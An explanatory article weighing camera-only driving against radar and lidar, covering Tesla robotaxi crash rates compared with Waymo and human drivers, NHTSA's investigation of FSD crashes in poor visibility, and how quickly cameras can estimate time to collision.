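The cost argument against lidar has weakened since 2021. Waymo says that lidar prices have fallen sharply over the past five years as more consumer cars have adopted it. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese news summary, puts the cost at around 1,000 yuan and says that lidar now appears in cars priced at about 100,000 yuan. Price can still affect safety by limiting how many cars have the system. Preventing half of all crashes in two million cars does more good than preventing 60% in one million.

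People drive by sight, so images contain enough information for software to drive about as well as a person, if it understands them as well as a person does. They may not be enough for it to drive better. Human drivers hit pedestrians on dark roads partly because they cannot see far enough, and a camera that relies on the same headlights has a similar limit.

When two sensors disagree, the software can give more weight to the more accurate one, as a Kalman filter does. In theory, a second measurement can then only help, provided that both sensors measured the same object and the software has an accurate estimate of how large each sensor's errors can be. If a radar echo that seems to come from a car really came from a metal sign, the software will give more weight to the wrong reading, because radar is usually more precise.

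So Tesla has identified a real problem, and two results already described support this. Late camera images made the Zoox network perform worse than no images, and cameras obscured by bad weather sometimes lowered the scores in *RAF*. But in both cases the misleading data came from the cameras. Retraining also recovered most of the loss at Zoox, which suggests engineers can solve much of the problem without removing a sensor.

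Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has reportedly taken a less absolute view in private. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek, Musk wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained at the time that no radar was good enough. If this second-hand account is accurate, the dispute is partly about which radars were on sale in 2021.

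Waymo argues that radar and lidar help because they measure distance directly, lidar supplies its own light at night, and the car has other sensors when one type fails. It also says that its newest lidar copes better with heavy road spray, and that radar gives the car more time to identify objects in rain and snow. These claims are consistent with the physics, but Waymo's announcement does not include test results with and without each sensor. The Uber car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but it still killed a pedestrian whom its radar had detected 5.6 seconds earlier.

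### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis are the closest thing to a camera-only group in the experiment. The most recent count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. It finds 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data since July 2025, 19 with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without. The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September, and had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September.

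That is one driverless crash for about every 83,000 miles. Waymo's much lower rate is not directly comparable, because it counts only crashes that IIHS judged possibly police-reportable, which made up 22% of the IIHS sample. The share of Tesla's crashes that would meet that standard is unknown, but it is probably higher than 22% because the 2025 rule change removed many minor bumps from the files.

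| Share of Tesla's 24 driverless crashes that were police-reportable | Reportable crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 22%, as in the IIHS sample | 2.6 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 100% | 12 |
| For comparison: Waymo in the IIHS study | 1.3 |
| For comparison: human drivers in the same urban areas as Waymo | 4.1 |

Tesla's results are either better than human drivers' or about three times as bad, depending on the share. They are worse than Waymo's in every row, but the comparison at 22% is based on about five crashes in a different city.

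The choice of human baseline matters just as much. Fortune (2026) reported 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. That is about four times the human rate if people have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, as Tesla says, but more than eight times the human rate if they have one every 500,000 miles, as a federal estimate suggests.

Tesla told investors in July that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal data already contained driverless crashes from May and June, so the claim depends heavily on what Tesla counts as "notable".

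Safety monitors make the earlier record even harder to interpret, because the crashes they prevent aren't counted. In Waymo's early driving around Phoenix, test drivers prevented 27 of the 29 contacts that the software would have had in simulation. If Tesla's monitors were half as effective, there would have been about 35 crashes without them instead of 19. Yet the raw crash rate was higher with monitors in early 2026 (about 17 per million miles) than without them later (about 12). The software, routes and reporting may all have changed, and the earlier mileage was an estimate, so the difference doesn't show that monitors cause crashes.

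Some of the crashes were not caused by the software. Motorhead identifies five in which a remote operator was driving. In others, someone else hit the Tesla. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes of the company's newest robotaxi, four of them driverless. One driverless Cybercab was hit from behind in traffic, and another was hit by a car in a car park. Lidar would have made little difference in the rear-end collision unless the Cybercab had room to move and a good reason to expect the impact.

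A few of the crashes look more like failures to measure short distances. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* lists two Teslas that backed into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph. In August, a robotaxi in Austin turned into an area closed off by bollards, stopped for several seconds and hit two bollards while trying to squeeze between them, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*. A short-range lidar measures such gaps to within centimetres, but it does not always prevent such collisions. Waymo's cars had short-range lidars when they hit at least 16 chains, gates and similar barriers.

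Tesla's and Waymo's fleets may also differ in how they drive. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition, summarised in its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit near schools. If that is true, speed rather than lidar would explain part of any gap between the two fleets.

### The investigation into poor visibility

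Federal investigators have looked more closely at Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Level 2 system in Tesla owners' cars, which requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

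Tesla has since updated the software that recognises poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In a July letter, the agency asked how far away FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The letter does not describe the document's contents, though the title is suggestive. The investigation was still open in early December.

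Glare and fog hardly affect radar, so a car with radar would probably have kept track of a moving vehicle ahead in such conditions. A stopped vehicle is harder for radar to distinguish from the stationary objects around it. The nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers, who also crash in low sun. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for the monthly mileage needed for that comparison. The suspected defect is that the system fails to recognise bad conditions and warn the driver, and Tesla might be able to fix that without adding a sensor.

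### Where direct measurement gains time

For a reversing or swerving vehicle, the benefit of radar and lidar depends on how long a camera needs to measure the same motion. A camera can estimate time to collision without knowing the distance:

time to collision = w / (rate of growth of w)

where w is the width of the other vehicle in the image. The table assumes the resolution of the images in Waymo's public dataset and an error of one pixel in each measurement of width. It gives the time that passes before a comparison of two images is accurate to about 10%.

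| Situation | Time a camera needs |
|---|---|
| Truck 2.5 m wide, 6 m away, reversing at 1.5 m/s | 0.07 s |
| Car 1.8 m wide, 25 m away, closing at 20 m/s | 0.1 s |
| The same car, 50 m away | 0.4 s |
| The same car, 100 m away | 1.4 s |

Radar measures closing speed within a few hundredths of a second in every row, but it gains almost nothing over the camera against the delivery truck in daylight. The camera may even give the earlier warning, since only it can detect the reversing light before the truck moves. When a vehicle is backing up, the delay that matters most is the wait to learn whether the driver will keep coming, and no sensor shortens that wait.

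At 100 metres, radar gives the car more than a second of extra time. This helps when the car is changing lanes on a motorway and another vehicle is approaching fast from behind. It helps much less when the car is waiting at a red light, because the car still cannot predict whether the driver behind will brake.

Cameras measure sideways motion better than forward radar does. When a car 20 metres ahead drifts towards the self-driving car's lane at 1 m/s, its image in the camera shifts by about ten pixels in a tenth of a second, while the radar registers only a small part of the movement. An oncoming car that crosses the centre line has usually been in view for several seconds, so the system has already measured how fast it is closing. The crossing changes the car's sideways position, which a good camera measures well in daylight.

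Radar and lidar add more at night, especially beside and behind the car. Headlights point forwards, so a camera that faces sideways or backwards depends on street lamps and the other vehicle's lights. Such a camera, like a driver checking the mirror, may barely see an unlit trailer swinging out of a dark yard, while lidar and radar would measure it as well as they do in daylight. In this case they could plausibly prevent a collision that an attentive driver would not, provided the car has room to avoid the trailer.
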